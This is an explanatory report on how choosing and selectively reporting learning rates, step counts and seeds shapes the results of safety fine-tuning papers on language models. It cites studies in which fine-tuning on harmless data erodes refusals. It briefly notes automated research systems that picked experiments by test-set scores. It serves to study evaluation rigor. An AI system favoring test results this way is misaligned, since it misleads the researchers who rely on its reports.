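# Selective reporting of favorable hyperparameter settings in safety fine-tuning papers

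## Learning rate, step count and the reported setting

Selective reporting of hyperparameter settings means training a model with several settings, looking at the results, and publishing some of the runs without telling readers about the rest. Hyperparameters are numbers a researcher fixes before training starts, such as the size of each adjustment to the model and the number of adjustments. The problem can arise anywhere in machine learning, but this report covers safety fine-tuning, research that trains safety properties into language models (refusing to help with a crime, for example) and tests whether those properties survive further training.

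Papers in this field usually report their main result at one learning rate and one step count, which may be the only setting tried or one of many. Cherry-picking would matter because results can depend heavily on these settings. But that sensitivity isn't evidence of cherry-picking, since the reported setting may not have been chosen for its result, and a paper may omit other runs only for lack of space.

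### What the settings control

A language model is a network with billions of numerical weights. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller, more specialized dataset. In each step, the training program draws a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on those examples. It then adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The batch size is the number of examples used in each step, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset, so the number of steps equals the number of epochs times the number of examples in the dataset, divided by the batch size.

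The learning rate scales each update to the model's weights. A schedule changes the learning rate during a run, often by letting it decay toward zero. The random seed is a number that determines the computer's random choices, including the order of the training examples. Some researchers train every weight, while others use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, using far fewer computing resources. A configuration, or setting, is one full set of these choices, and a paper's headline setting is the configuration behind its main result.

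Learning rate and step count belong together because they jointly limit how far training can carry the weights from where they began. Write *w* for the weights, η for the learning rate and *u* for the direction that the training program computes at a given step. Each step does this:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × *u*

After *T* steps the total movement is the sum of *T* such terms. AdamW, a common algorithm for computing *u*, rescales it so that a single step moves any one weight by roughly η at most. If every step pushes a weight the same way, the weight travels about η × *T*. If the steps point in random directions they partly cancel, and the distance grows more like η × √*T*. Either way, doubling the learning rate doubles the reach, and extra steps extend it. (The schedule counts too. A learning rate that falls in a straight line to zero halves η × *T*, so a paper that gives a starting rate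 and no schedule has left the setting half described.)

Distance may matter for safety because a safety-trained model sits in a "safe basin", a region of weights within which it keeps refusing, and further training can push the weights out. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) takes this explanation from earlier work. The edge of the basin may be abrupt. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) points to experiments in which models stayed stable for several steps and then failed rapidly rather than declining smoothly. Where that happens, a good result at one step count is very weak evidence about a slightly longer run.

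### How papers score safety

Researchers usually measure safety by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests and calculating the share it answers. This share is the harmful response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. There are two common ways to decide what counts as an answer. Keyword matching, which takes little computing power, uses a script to look for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as harmful. The other method is to give the request and the response to a second language model, the judge, with instructions for grading.

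Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, applied both methods to the same outputs and found that the keyword count erred in both directions. One model, asked for a forum post pushing a "secret" betting strategy, wrote a post about responsible gambling instead. The script counted the post as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase. Another model gave instructions for smuggling illegal substances onto a flight. The script counted this harmful answer as a refusal because the word "illegal" was on its list.

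The totals also depended on the scoring method. After OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned for one epoch on a harmless dataset, keyword matching flagged 44.6% of its responses and the GPT-4 judge flagged 31.8%, even though the model's weights were the same.

GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and the rates below from Qi and colleagues count only the 5s, which are responses that fulfill the harmful request completely. This is a fairly strict measure, because a response with plainly prohibited content that falls short of what the user wanted gets a 4 and isn't counted.

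### One grid in full

A sweep is a set of training runs in which researchers vary one or more hyperparameters. The search space is the range of values they draw from, and the selection rule is how they choose one configuration from those tried, whether or not they state it. Qi and colleagues published all the results of a small sweep, so readers can see what they would miss if only one were reported. The result is historical and comes from an old model, so the percentages should not be read as a description of current systems.

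The model was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open chat model from Meta that already had safety training. The dataset was Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, from which the researchers had removed 1,902 safety-related examples, leaving about 50,000. They trained all the weights for one epoch, at two learning rates and four batch sizes. Because every run lasted one epoch, the batch size determined the number of steps. Batches of 128 make about 390 steps, and batches of 16 make about 3,125. They then tested each model on 330 harmful requests from 11 categories. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a harmful response to one of the 330 requests (0.3%). The harmful response rates after fine-tuning were as follows.

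| Learning rate | Batch 128 (about 390 steps) | Batch 64 (about 780 steps) | Batch 32 (about 1,560 steps) | Batch 16 (about 3,125 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 23.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.2% | 31.5% | 37.9% | 46.4% |

A reader who saw only the 15.8% would probably conclude that harmless fine-tuning weakens a safeguard but leaves a model that still refuses, or at least doesn't fully comply, about five times in six. A reader who saw only the 46.4% would conclude that it comes close to destroying the safeguard, even though the model, data, test and judge were the same. Both would be right that fine-tuning did damage, since every cell is far above 0.3%, but they would disagree by a factor of three about how much.

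Some of the differences in the grid are too small to mean anything. The two mildest cells, 15.8% and 16.1%, differ by one request out of 330 (52 versus 53). The extremes are more than thirty percentage points apart, far more than the standard error of two to three points that comes from sampling 330 requests for each cell. The grid has only one figure per cell, so it doesn't show how much each would change on a second run with a new seed.

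The learning rate seems to have mattered more than the step count. A run at 2 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16 had about three times the η × *T* of a run at 5 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 128, yet its harmful-answer rate was 23.6%, compared with 34.2% for the other. Adding steps by training for more epochs at the official settings didn't raise the harmful-answer rate, which was 16.7% after three epochs and 13.0% after five. The researchers suggest that an overfitted model gets worse at everything, including producing harmful answers. η × *T* therefore limits how far the weights can move but is a poor predictor of the effect on safety, so a reader can't calculate the other results from one published cell.

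### Which cell became the headline

Qi and colleagues do not appear to have chosen the setting for their main result on this model and dataset to strengthen their case. They used the learning rate and batch size that Meta's fine-tuning guidelines recommended, said so in the paper, and reported all eight cells of the grid. The main result, 16.1% in the top left cell, differs from the mildest figure in the grid by one request. Because they were arguing that fine-tuning harms safety, using a result from the mild end of the grid worked against them.

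The higher learning rate was still a plausible choice, since the same researchers used 5 × 10⁻⁵ on the same model in their experiments with deliberately harmful data, though they call it "more aggressive" for ordinary use. Another team with a different recipe could have reported 34.2% in the main table in good faith. Choices like this, which a researcher could reasonably have made differently and which can change the result, are called researcher degrees of freedom.

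The rule for choosing hyperparameters can also differ within one paper. Qi and colleagues tested LoRA and two other parameter-efficient methods as well. For runs that imitated an attacker, they searched for the best hyperparameters, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. For runs that imitated an ordinary user, they used the officially recommended values. Both rules are sensible and both are stated, but the resulting percentages measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly.

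A comparison of two training methods can hide a difference in settings. After one epoch on Alpaca, the harmful response rate was 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% with all the weights trained. This gap doesn't show that LoRA is harder on safety, because the two runs used different batch sizes. Readers can notice this because the full grid includes a run that trained all the weights with batches of 16, as the LoRA run did, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Its rate was 23.6%, which removes most of the difference. That comparison isn't clean either, since the LoRA run had a learning rate five times higher and trained a different set of weights.

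The result also depends on the test. The model that scored 16.1% scored 5.2% on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, when its responses were graded by keyword matching.

### Later evidence

The learning rate also affects safety in models newer than Llama-2. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three later open models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, on seven tasks including school mathematics, medical questions and translation. They trained each model at both 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate substantially increased the loss of safety in all three models and on most of the tasks. It also tended to improve task accuracy, so an ordinary developer, who is watching accuracy, has a reason to choose the setting that does more harm.

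Earlier work had found that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang and colleagues conjecture from their own results that this work may have looked reassuring partly because it used conservative learning rates on models that already had strong safety training. Their conjecture agrees with the view of Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, that poor optimization choices often cause the damage.

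The seed, which the Llama-2 grid left out, got its own study. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, held the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size at 64, and trained each combination of two models and two datasets five times, changing only the seed. (They also cut the datasets to the same length, because with a fixed batch size and number of epochs a longer dataset means more steps, and nobody could then say whether the content or the extra training had made the difference.)

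In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained for four epochs answered 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. The models in that test chose their words partly at random, so the gap reflects chance in the responses as well as in training. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness either rose or stayed at its raised level with more epochs, whereas in the 2023 Llama-2 runs it ended slightly lower. Whether more epochs raise or lower harmfulness apparently depends on the model and the data.

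A spread of nine points is larger than several of the differences in the Llama-2 grid, such as the one between 20.6% and 23.6%, but smaller than the thirty points between the extremes. However, Qi and colleagues turned off the randomness in the responses, so any noise in their grid would come only from training. We can't tell how large that noise was because they ran each cell only once.

Most papers report the result for only one setting. If the 2023 paper had done the same, printing 16.1% and leaving out the grid, the figure would still be accurate and the setting would still be the one Meta recommended. But someone planning to train the same model on the same data, with a somewhat higher learning rate and smaller batches, would not have known that the figure could be close to 50%.

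## When choosing a setting becomes a researcher degree of freedom

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology, where Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used it in *False-Positive Psychology* for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analyzing data, such as how many people to recruit, which observations to exclude and which conditions to compare. These decisions often have no single right answer. In the roughly 30 articles they reviewed, some researchers discarded reaction times under 100 milliseconds as "too fast" while others discarded anything under 300. Either cutoff is defensible, so a researcher can easily justify choosing the one that gives a publishable result.

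Simmons and colleagues tested how much this flexibility matters by simulating experiments with no real effect. They drew the data for every group from the same distribution, ran a set of reasonable analyses on each of 15,000 samples, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. A single test fixed in advance would give a false positive about 5% of the time.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
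|---|---|
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Choose between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment and reported that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger. Everything in their short report was true, but they left out a third song that some students had heard, most of the survey questions, and the fact that they had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. They also gave only the result adjusted for father's age. Without that adjustment, the difference was smaller and not significant.

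Learning rates and step counts can also be researcher degrees of freedom, since the definition includes decisions about collecting data. Changing the learning rate is more like redesigning the experiment than changing the cutoff in the reaction-time example, because it produces a new model with new responses instead of reanalyzing existing data.

### One run can be enough

Researchers can run into this problem even if they try only one analysis. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes four procedures, using *y* for the data, φ for the analyst's choices and *T* for the resulting test.

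- *T*(*y*): only one test is possible, and the analyst runs it.
- *T*(*y*; φ): several tests are possible, and the analyst picks one before seeing the data.
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): the analyst runs one test but picks it in light of the data, and would have picked another if the data had been different. This is the garden of forking paths.
- *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)): the analyst runs many tests and reports the best one. Gelman and Loken call this fishing.

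They give the example of a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to do better or worse on a mathematics test depending on whether the problems concern health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher runs one test and honestly says so, but several patterns in the data would each have led to a significant result that fit the theory. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, calls this "multiple potential testing".

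Suppose a team fine-tunes a model once at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, gets a striking result and writes it up. If the result had been dull, they would have tried 5 × 10⁻⁵. They have no unreported runs, but their paper still had two chances of containing a striking result.

Ordinary tuning under a stated rule differs from selective reporting. The researchers decide in advance which range to search and which measurement they will use to choose a setting, then follow that plan and report it. Their choice still depends on the data, but readers can allow for this because they know the rule and it was fixed in advance.

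### Five ways of arriving at a setting

Copying a learning rate from earlier work is normally neither selective reporting nor a forking path, because the researchers fixed the value before they had any results. It becomes a forking path if they would have switched to another published value after a disappointing run. There are often enough precedents to make this possible. Gelman and Loken describe two papers on women's menstrual cycles published in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, which its authors called standard practice in their field, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Fine-tuning researchers can likewise cite respectable sources for 2 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ or 2 × 10⁻⁴. A citation therefore shows that a value is defensible, but not that the researchers would have kept it whatever the results.

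A team might raise the learning rate run by run and stop the sweep once the effect appears. This is a forking path even if the effect appears on the first run, because a different result would have led to more runs. If the effect appears on the fourth run and the paper omits the first three, this is also selective reporting. Psychologists call the equivalent practice optional stopping. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who started with 10 observations per group, tested again after each new one, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 observations. This procedure produced a false positive 22% of the time.

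Optional stopping can also happen within a single training run, if researchers test the model every hundred steps and stop when the harmful response rate reaches the level they hoped for. The parallel with the simulations is looser here, because only chance moved the simulated results, whereas a safeguard may really weaken between step 300 and step 400. In that case, the score at step 300 would be accurate for that step.

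Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss is not a researcher degree of freedom if the authors settled on this rule beforehand and say so. Validation loss is the model's error on examples held back from the fine-tuning dataset, and calculating it doesn't require sending the model any harmful requests. The choice therefore can't favor a setting because its safety score came out well by luck. It can still shift the safety score systematically, because a learning rate that is better for the task may be worse for safety, as Zhang and colleagues found. That shift is a real consequence of tuning for the task, and a reader who knows the rule can interpret it. The choice does become a researcher degree of freedom if the authors saw the safety scores before deciding between lowest validation loss, highest task accuracy and last checkpoint.

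Choosing a setting by the same safety score that the paper later reports is selective reporting if the paper leaves out the other settings. If the paper discloses the whole sweep and the selection rule, the choice is neither selective reporting nor a forking path, but the winning score is still likely to be somewhat better than a new run with the same setting would give. Scoring the winning model on a new set of harmful requests removes the luck that came from the original requests, but not the luck of the training seed, because both scores come from the same trained model.

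Software can select favorable results without anyone intending it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers automatically. Both systems chose which experiments to report using scores that drew on test set results, and favored experiments that did well on the test set even when their training or validation results were weak.

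The hardest case to classify is a search range that researchers narrowed after unreported pilot runs. The classification depends on what they looked at in the pilots. If they dropped learning rates at which training broke down and the model produced gibberish, they did ordinary engineering, although a sentence about it would help. If they kept the part of the range where the safety effect was visible, the range is a forking path and omitting the pilots is selective reporting, even if the paper reports every run of the final sweep. A reader would have no reason to suspect that the grid was incomplete. Simmons and colleagues mention the same loophole in psychology, where researchers can decide afterward whether early data belonged to a pilot or to the actual experiment.

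The range of hyperparameter settings searched can determine a paper's conclusion, as Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. They repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, on an image-recognition task. The original researchers had tuned the learning rate for every optimizer but left the other hyperparameters of one, Adam, at their defaults, and Adam did worse than simpler optimizers. When Cooper and colleagues tuned one more of Adam's hyperparameters, the difference essentially vanished. They call the original study excellent research and don't suggest that anyone picked the range to make Adam look bad.

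### The argument step by step

The case against an undisclosed choice of setting has four premises:

1. More than one setting was defensible.
2. The result differs among those settings.
3. The authors' choice depended on the result.
4. The paper doesn't tell the reader this.

The headline number is therefore weaker evidence for the paper's claim than it would be if the authors had fixed the setting in advance.

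An invented example shows why. Suppose a good defense keeps the harmful response rate low at 90% of the defensible settings, and a poor defense does so at 20%. If the authors fixed one setting in advance, a low rate is 4.5 times as likely with the good defense as with the poor one. Now suppose they tried five settings and reported the best. The good defense will almost certainly give a low rate at one of them, but the poor defense will too 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so the ratio falls to about 1.5. Both papers could print the same number, yet one gives much less reason to believe in the defense. (This treats the five settings as independent. Neighboring learning rates tend to behave alike, so a real search of five would probably weaken the evidence less.)

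Outsiders can check the first two premises by looking up what other researchers use and rerunning the training. Both held for the Llama-2 grid that Qi and colleagues published. The fourth premise is partly visible in the paper, but the third usually isn't visible at all, and establishing the other three does not show that the authors selected anything. In a forking path, even the authors may not know whether they did, because they never had to decide what they would have done with a different result.

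*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which studies research that uses language models to label text, defines two terms for how sensitive a conclusion is to the configuration, not for what a researcher did. Risk is the probability of reaching a false conclusion when a researcher picks at random among reasonable configurations. Feasibility means that at least one configuration would produce a particular wrong conclusion.

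If the choice of setting didn't depend on the result, selection doesn't bias the headline number, though the number may still apply only to a narrow range of settings. If the choice did depend on the result and the paper explains how, readers can discount the number themselves. Even if all four premises hold, the claim may still be true. Gelman and Loken say that the findings they criticize aren't necessarily wrong, only less well supported than they look.

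Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity combined with the wish for a publishable result, which lets researchers convince themselves that the choice that worked was also the right one. They include themselves among these researchers, and their argument doesn't assume bad intent.

### Objections from machine learning

Machine learning papers rarely rely on p-values, so the 60.7% in the simulations has no direct counterpart in a fine-tuning paper. In its strict form, Gelman and Loken's argument is also about p-values, which depend on what the analyst would have done with other data. But the four premises don't mention significance, and the invented example works without it. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) compared errors in psychology and machine learning and found that researchers in both fields optimize for an unstated target, which is significance in psychology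 and beating the best published result in machine learning. They write that a single score reported without the variation due to hyperparameters and seeds represents the best case rather than the expected one. More significance testing wouldn't solve the problem, since Cooper and colleagues could draw opposite conclusions from the two search ranges in the optimizer comparison even with confidence intervals around the results.

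Another objection is that the effects are too large for selection to matter. Gelman and Loken concede that multiple comparisons would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples, small measurement errors and low variation. In the Llama-2 grid, no choice among the eight cells could have hidden the damage, but the size of the damage depended heavily on the cell. Testing more requests would have made each percentage more precise without bringing the cells closer together, because most of the gap between the extremes probably comes from the settings themselves. So the objection works for a claim that an effect exists, if the effect appears at every plausible setting, but not for a claim about how large the effect is.

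The most serious objection is that tuning is part of the method. Nobody would judge a training method at a learning rate that doesn't suit it, and anyone who uses the method will tune it too. This is right, but it means the method consists of the training algorithm, the search range and the selection rule together. The paper should describe all three, and its headline number should be what the whole procedure gives on a fresh test. Other people also need to be able to follow the procedure. A developer who tunes for accuracy on medical questions won't necessarily arrive at a learning rate that the authors chose for its refusal score, and so may never see the published score.

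In practice, researchers may have no written procedure for choosing hyperparameters. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, cite a survey of two leading conferences from 2019 and 2020 which found that researchers had tuned around 45% of hyperparameters by hand. Hand-tuning isn't misconduct and may find good settings, but someone who adjusts the learning rate after each result may struggle to say afterward what the rule was. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, treat hyperparameter search as deep learning's version of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant. They accept that researchers often can't predict good values in advance. They suggest stating the range or the tuning algorithm instead, and keeping exploratory runs clearly separate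 from the runs that test the hypothesis.

### Related practices and the comparison with psychology

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) catalogues practices that can undermine results but fall short of fraud. Several are closely related to selecting a favorable hyperparameter setting. Over-hyping means tuning hyperparameters on the same data used to produce the reported score, as when researchers choose a setting by its final safety score. A golden seed is a random seed that researchers keep because it gave a good result. With undertuned baselines, researchers tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, so the selection affects a comparison rather than a single number.

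These practices do more damage in combination. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) demonstrated this in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* with a prediction method they invented for the purpose and didn't expect to beat the standard one. In a preregistered test, the two methods performed almost identically. The researchers then changed how they generated the data, dropped the standard method from the comparison and reported only the conditions that favored their own method, which now looked better than the remaining competitors. They had a plausible excuse for each step, such as the need to keep a paper short. They also point out that reporting only the most relevant conditions is often legitimate, but becomes questionable when it serves to confirm what researchers hoped to find.

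Hullman and colleagues find parallels between machine learning and psychology at every stage of research, from preparing the data to communicating the claims. Machine learning researchers often don't report how many models they trained or what negative results they got before the result they highlight, much as psychologists leave out analyses that didn't work. But social psychologists mostly look for causes, often with small samples, noisy measurements and theories that predict only the direction of an effect, while machine learning researchers mostly want a model that predicts well on a benchmark. A claim that a model reached a certain score on one dataset can be true even if the result doesn't hold elsewhere. Safety fine-tuning seems to fall between the two fields. Its papers report benchmark scores but often use them to support causal claims, such as that harmless training weakens refusal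 or that a new method prevents this, and these claims are supposed to hold for more than one learning rate.

Replication is also less informative in machine learning than in psychology. Gelman and Loken describe a team of psychologists who found a large, significant effect and repeated the experiment on a large new sample before publishing. They estimated that the repeat had a better than 99% chance of confirming the effect, but it found nothing (p = 0.59). Testing new people exposed the error, whereas rerunning a published training configuration is a weaker test, because the same code, data and seed may give nearly the same number however the configuration was chosen. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that a selected configuration can also look reproducible in studies that use language models as research tools. Rerunning with a new seed would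 show whether the original result was a lucky run, but finding out whether it depends on the learning rate requires runs at other defensible learning rates.

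## Which safety claims a selected setting can support

How much a hand-picked setting weakens a paper depends on what the researchers claim. Safety fine-tuning papers contain four main kinds of claim. Below, *H*(*s*) is the harmful response rate after fine-tuning at setting *s*, and *H*₀ is the rate before fine-tuning.

- Existence: fine-tuning can damage safety. At least one setting has *H*(*s*) > *H*₀.
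- Typical case: fine-tuning usually damages safety. Most of the settings that people really use have *H*(*s*) > *H*₀.
- Worst case: a safeguard survives fine-tuning within stated limits. *H*(*s*) stays under a stated ceiling at every setting inside those limits, such as every learning rate up to 10⁻⁴ for up to 1,000 steps.
- Comparison: method A is safer than method B. *H* is lower for A than for B when some rule picks a setting for each.

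| Claim | Setting that flatters it | Can one selected setting establish it? | What else to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Aggressive, such as a high learning rate | Yes, if the damage recurs in new runs | The rate before fine-tuning, several seeds, and whether the model still works |
| Typical case | Aggressive (or gentle, if the claim is that damage is rare) | No | Where the settings came from, how much each one counts, and any excluded runs |
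| Worst case | A gentle attack | No, though one failure refutes the claim | The limits, and the strongest attacks tried within them |
| Comparison | One that suits A better than B | Only for that setting | How the researchers tuned each method, and whether the order holds at other settings |

Whether a setting is favorable depends on the claim it is meant to support. A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ makes it easier to show that harmless data breaks a safeguard, but harder to show that a defense holds up.

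### One damaging run, one surviving run

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides strong evidence for the existence claim. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples for five epochs, or about 25 steps, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 20. The harmful response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, averaged over two seeds.

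How the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ was chosen doesn't matter for this claim. Even if it were the most destructive of fifty rates tried, the model would still have lost most of its refusals at that rate, and anyone could repeat the run. Selection would matter if the effect were small, because the worst of many noisy runs can look damaging by luck. Repeating the run with new seeds would show whether that had happened, but luck is a very unlikely explanation for a rise of 69 points.

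The model's general ability after fine-tuning matters more. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so a developer who checked the model would probably have discarded it. Under the same recipe, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of harmful responses rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU score fell by less than five points. The Qwen run is better evidence that somebody could damage a safeguard without noticing.

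Guo and colleagues also call the damage "pervasive", which is closer to a claim about the typical case. They found it in two model families, on two datasets and with extra safety training beforehand. But they ran all their ordinary full-weight fine-tuning on harmless data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. When they trained Llama with LoRA on the same number of examples, the harmful response rate was 2.4%, lower than at the start, and it reached 44.8% only with 5,000 examples. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so LoRA may not explain the whole difference. The experiments show that the damage is widespread under one recipe, but not how common it is across the recipes people use.

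Success at one setting cannot establish a worst-case claim. If a team shows that a safeguard survives 100 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, an attacker can still choose any higher rate or longer run, all of which remain untested. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), all 72 training runs against defended models left the models more harmful than at release. A single failure refutes a worst-case claim, so the 25-step run on Llama disproves any claim that this model's refusals survive harmless fine-tuning within limits that include that recipe.

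### What usually happens

To claim that a result usually holds, researchers need a population of settings to test. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) based their settings partly on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They identified the model families and low-compute fine-tuning methods that appeared most often there, then trained four models with four of the methods on harmless conversations. They used learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, trained for one or five epochs, and repeated each run three times. Across 235 fine-tuned models, the average safety score fell by 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

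That average combines effects in opposite directions. LoRA and a related method that adds small trained parts inside the model mostly preserved safety or improved it a little. Two methods that train extra input vectors and leave the model's own weights unchanged more often reduced it. Each method got roughly a quarter of the runs, but LoRA accounted for about 48,000 of the roughly 50,000 adapter files the researchers collected from the site. An average weighted by real use would be almost entirely LoRA, so it would probably look more reassuring than the published one.

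Excluding models also affects which safety claims a study can support. Taraghi and colleagues started with 264 models and dropped 29. Ten produced invalid outputs, mostly after training at high learning rates or with particular combinations of method and data, and 19 had become much worse at conversation. Dropping them is sensible for a claim about typical cases, since few people would deploy a broken model. It would be a serious flaw in a worst-case study, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst damage. They found that learning rate had little effect on safety, but they had already removed many of the runs in which a high rate did the most harm to the model overall. Another 96 models, trained on programming data and all at the lower rate, showed a significant drop in safety, although matched comparisons found no significant difference between programming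 and conversation data.

Another approach is to test models that other people have already fine-tuned, so that the research team doesn't choose the training settings. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) did this with public descendants of two small models. Safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average in the Llama-3.2-1B family and slightly higher in the Qwen3-1.7B family. Han and Takahashi describe the overall pattern as "not a uniform safety collapse".

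The sample of eight Llama models and four Qwen models is small and not random. Han and Takahashi preferred well-documented models and deliberately included some that their makers had trained to be unsafe. One of the eight Llama models is Meta's original, from before its safety training, and without it the average loss is 3.1 points. A safety score can also improve for a bad reason. One Qwen model gained 18 points on safety while its refusals of harmless requests rose by almost 30 points. Still, this design has an advantage over any sweep for typical-case claims, because the settings come from people who were trying to build something.

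How two methods compare depends on how each is tuned, but results at one setting can support a ranking if researchers check that it holds at other settings. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety-alignment methods, includes such a check. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ lowered the robustness scores but did not change the order of the methods.

### The dispute over benign fine-tuning

The debate over whether harmless ("benign") training data damages safety mixes several of these claims. Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that this damage is not inevitable and that poor optimization choices often cause it.

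The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers, and varied the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, so it works much like a larger batch and leaves fewer updates. A gentler setting can look safe only because the model has learned less, so they trained for more epochs at those settings and measured usefulness as well as harm.

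The table compares their default run on Dolly with the one they call the "best tuned model".

| Test | Default | Best tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, AdvBench (keyword matching) | 15.96% | 4.62% |
| Harmful responses, SafetyInstruct | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 57.50% | 48.85% |
| Toxic continuations, RealToxicityPrompts | 5.66% | 6.37% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 80.48% | 74.76% |
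| Utility, MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 4.46 | 4.89 |
| Truthfulness, TruthfulQA | 32.58 | 37.22 |

The utility score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, went up while harm went down. (Elsewhere the paper gives the default model's utility as 3.88, which would make the improvement larger.) But the tuned model answered fewer harmless requests, as did the tuned versions of two other models, from the Qwen and Phi families. When the researchers trained Llama on Alpaca, tuning cut harmful responses from 18.46% to 8.08%, but utility fell from 4.98 to 4.67. Better settings greatly reduced harm in both cases, but whether they also reduced usefulness depends on the dataset and on how usefulness is measured.

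The researchers probably chose the setting on the same test they used to report its result. They plotted their sweep by harmful response rate and utility, and they describe no separate set of prompts for making the choice. They also don't give a selection rule, results from several seeds, or the exact combination they chose. The label shows that this is a selected result, but a fresh run at the same setting might not do quite as well as 4.62%.

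Harmful responses on AdvBench fell by 71%, from 83 out of 520 to 24, and luck with the prompts can't explain most of that drop. The other tests used different prompts, so they help show whether the improvement extends beyond AdvBench. Harmful responses fell by 42% on SafetyInstruct and 15% on WildJailbreak, while toxicity rose slightly. This pattern could come from choosing the setting by its AdvBench score or from ordinary differences between the tests. None of these tests rules out a lucky seed.

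Keyword matching can miscount, and this list of safe phrases includes "Hello!". But harm scores from a GPT-4o judge showed a change in the same direction, with the average falling from 1.594 to 1.338 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The default figure of 15.96% is close to the 16.1% in Qi and colleagues' Llama-2 grid only by coincidence, since the dataset, requests and scoring method were all different. A better comparison is the AdvBench score by keyword matching after training on Alpaca, which was 5.2% for Qi and colleagues and 18.46% for the default run of Kwak and colleagues. Both teams used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but Qi and colleagues trained with batches of 128, and Kwak and colleagues with batches of 8 on each of two processors. The smaller batches may explain some of the gap, as may different keyword lists or training lengths. If the smaller batches do, part of the improvement from tuning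 came from starting at a worse setting than the one behind the 2023 headline result.

The tuned run refutes the idea that training this model on Dolly must produce a harmful response rate of around 16%. It doesn't quite refute the stricter idea that fine-tuning always does some damage, because 24 harmful responses is probably still more than the original model would have given. The stricter idea is a claim about every case, so one good counterexample is enough to refute it, and the same paper reports one. After training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset, the model gave no harmful responses on AdvBench and scored 4.83 for utility.

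The same sweep supports the existence claim, since at 5 × 10⁻⁵ the harmful response rate stayed high however long training continued. Guo and colleagues used that learning rate for their 75.4%. Both teams can be right, because a safeguard can mostly survive at some settings and be destroyed at another. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) similarly reports that harm from specially chosen harmless examples climbed to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, and it recommends a lower rate as a simple protection.

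The claim that poor choices "often" cause the damage is harder to support, because a sweep doesn't show how often people make those choices. A developer also might not consider them poor. MT-Bench measures general conversation, which Llama-2-7B-Chat could already do, and a developer with a more specific task may have good reason to prefer a higher learning rate.

### Choosing settings by a capability goal

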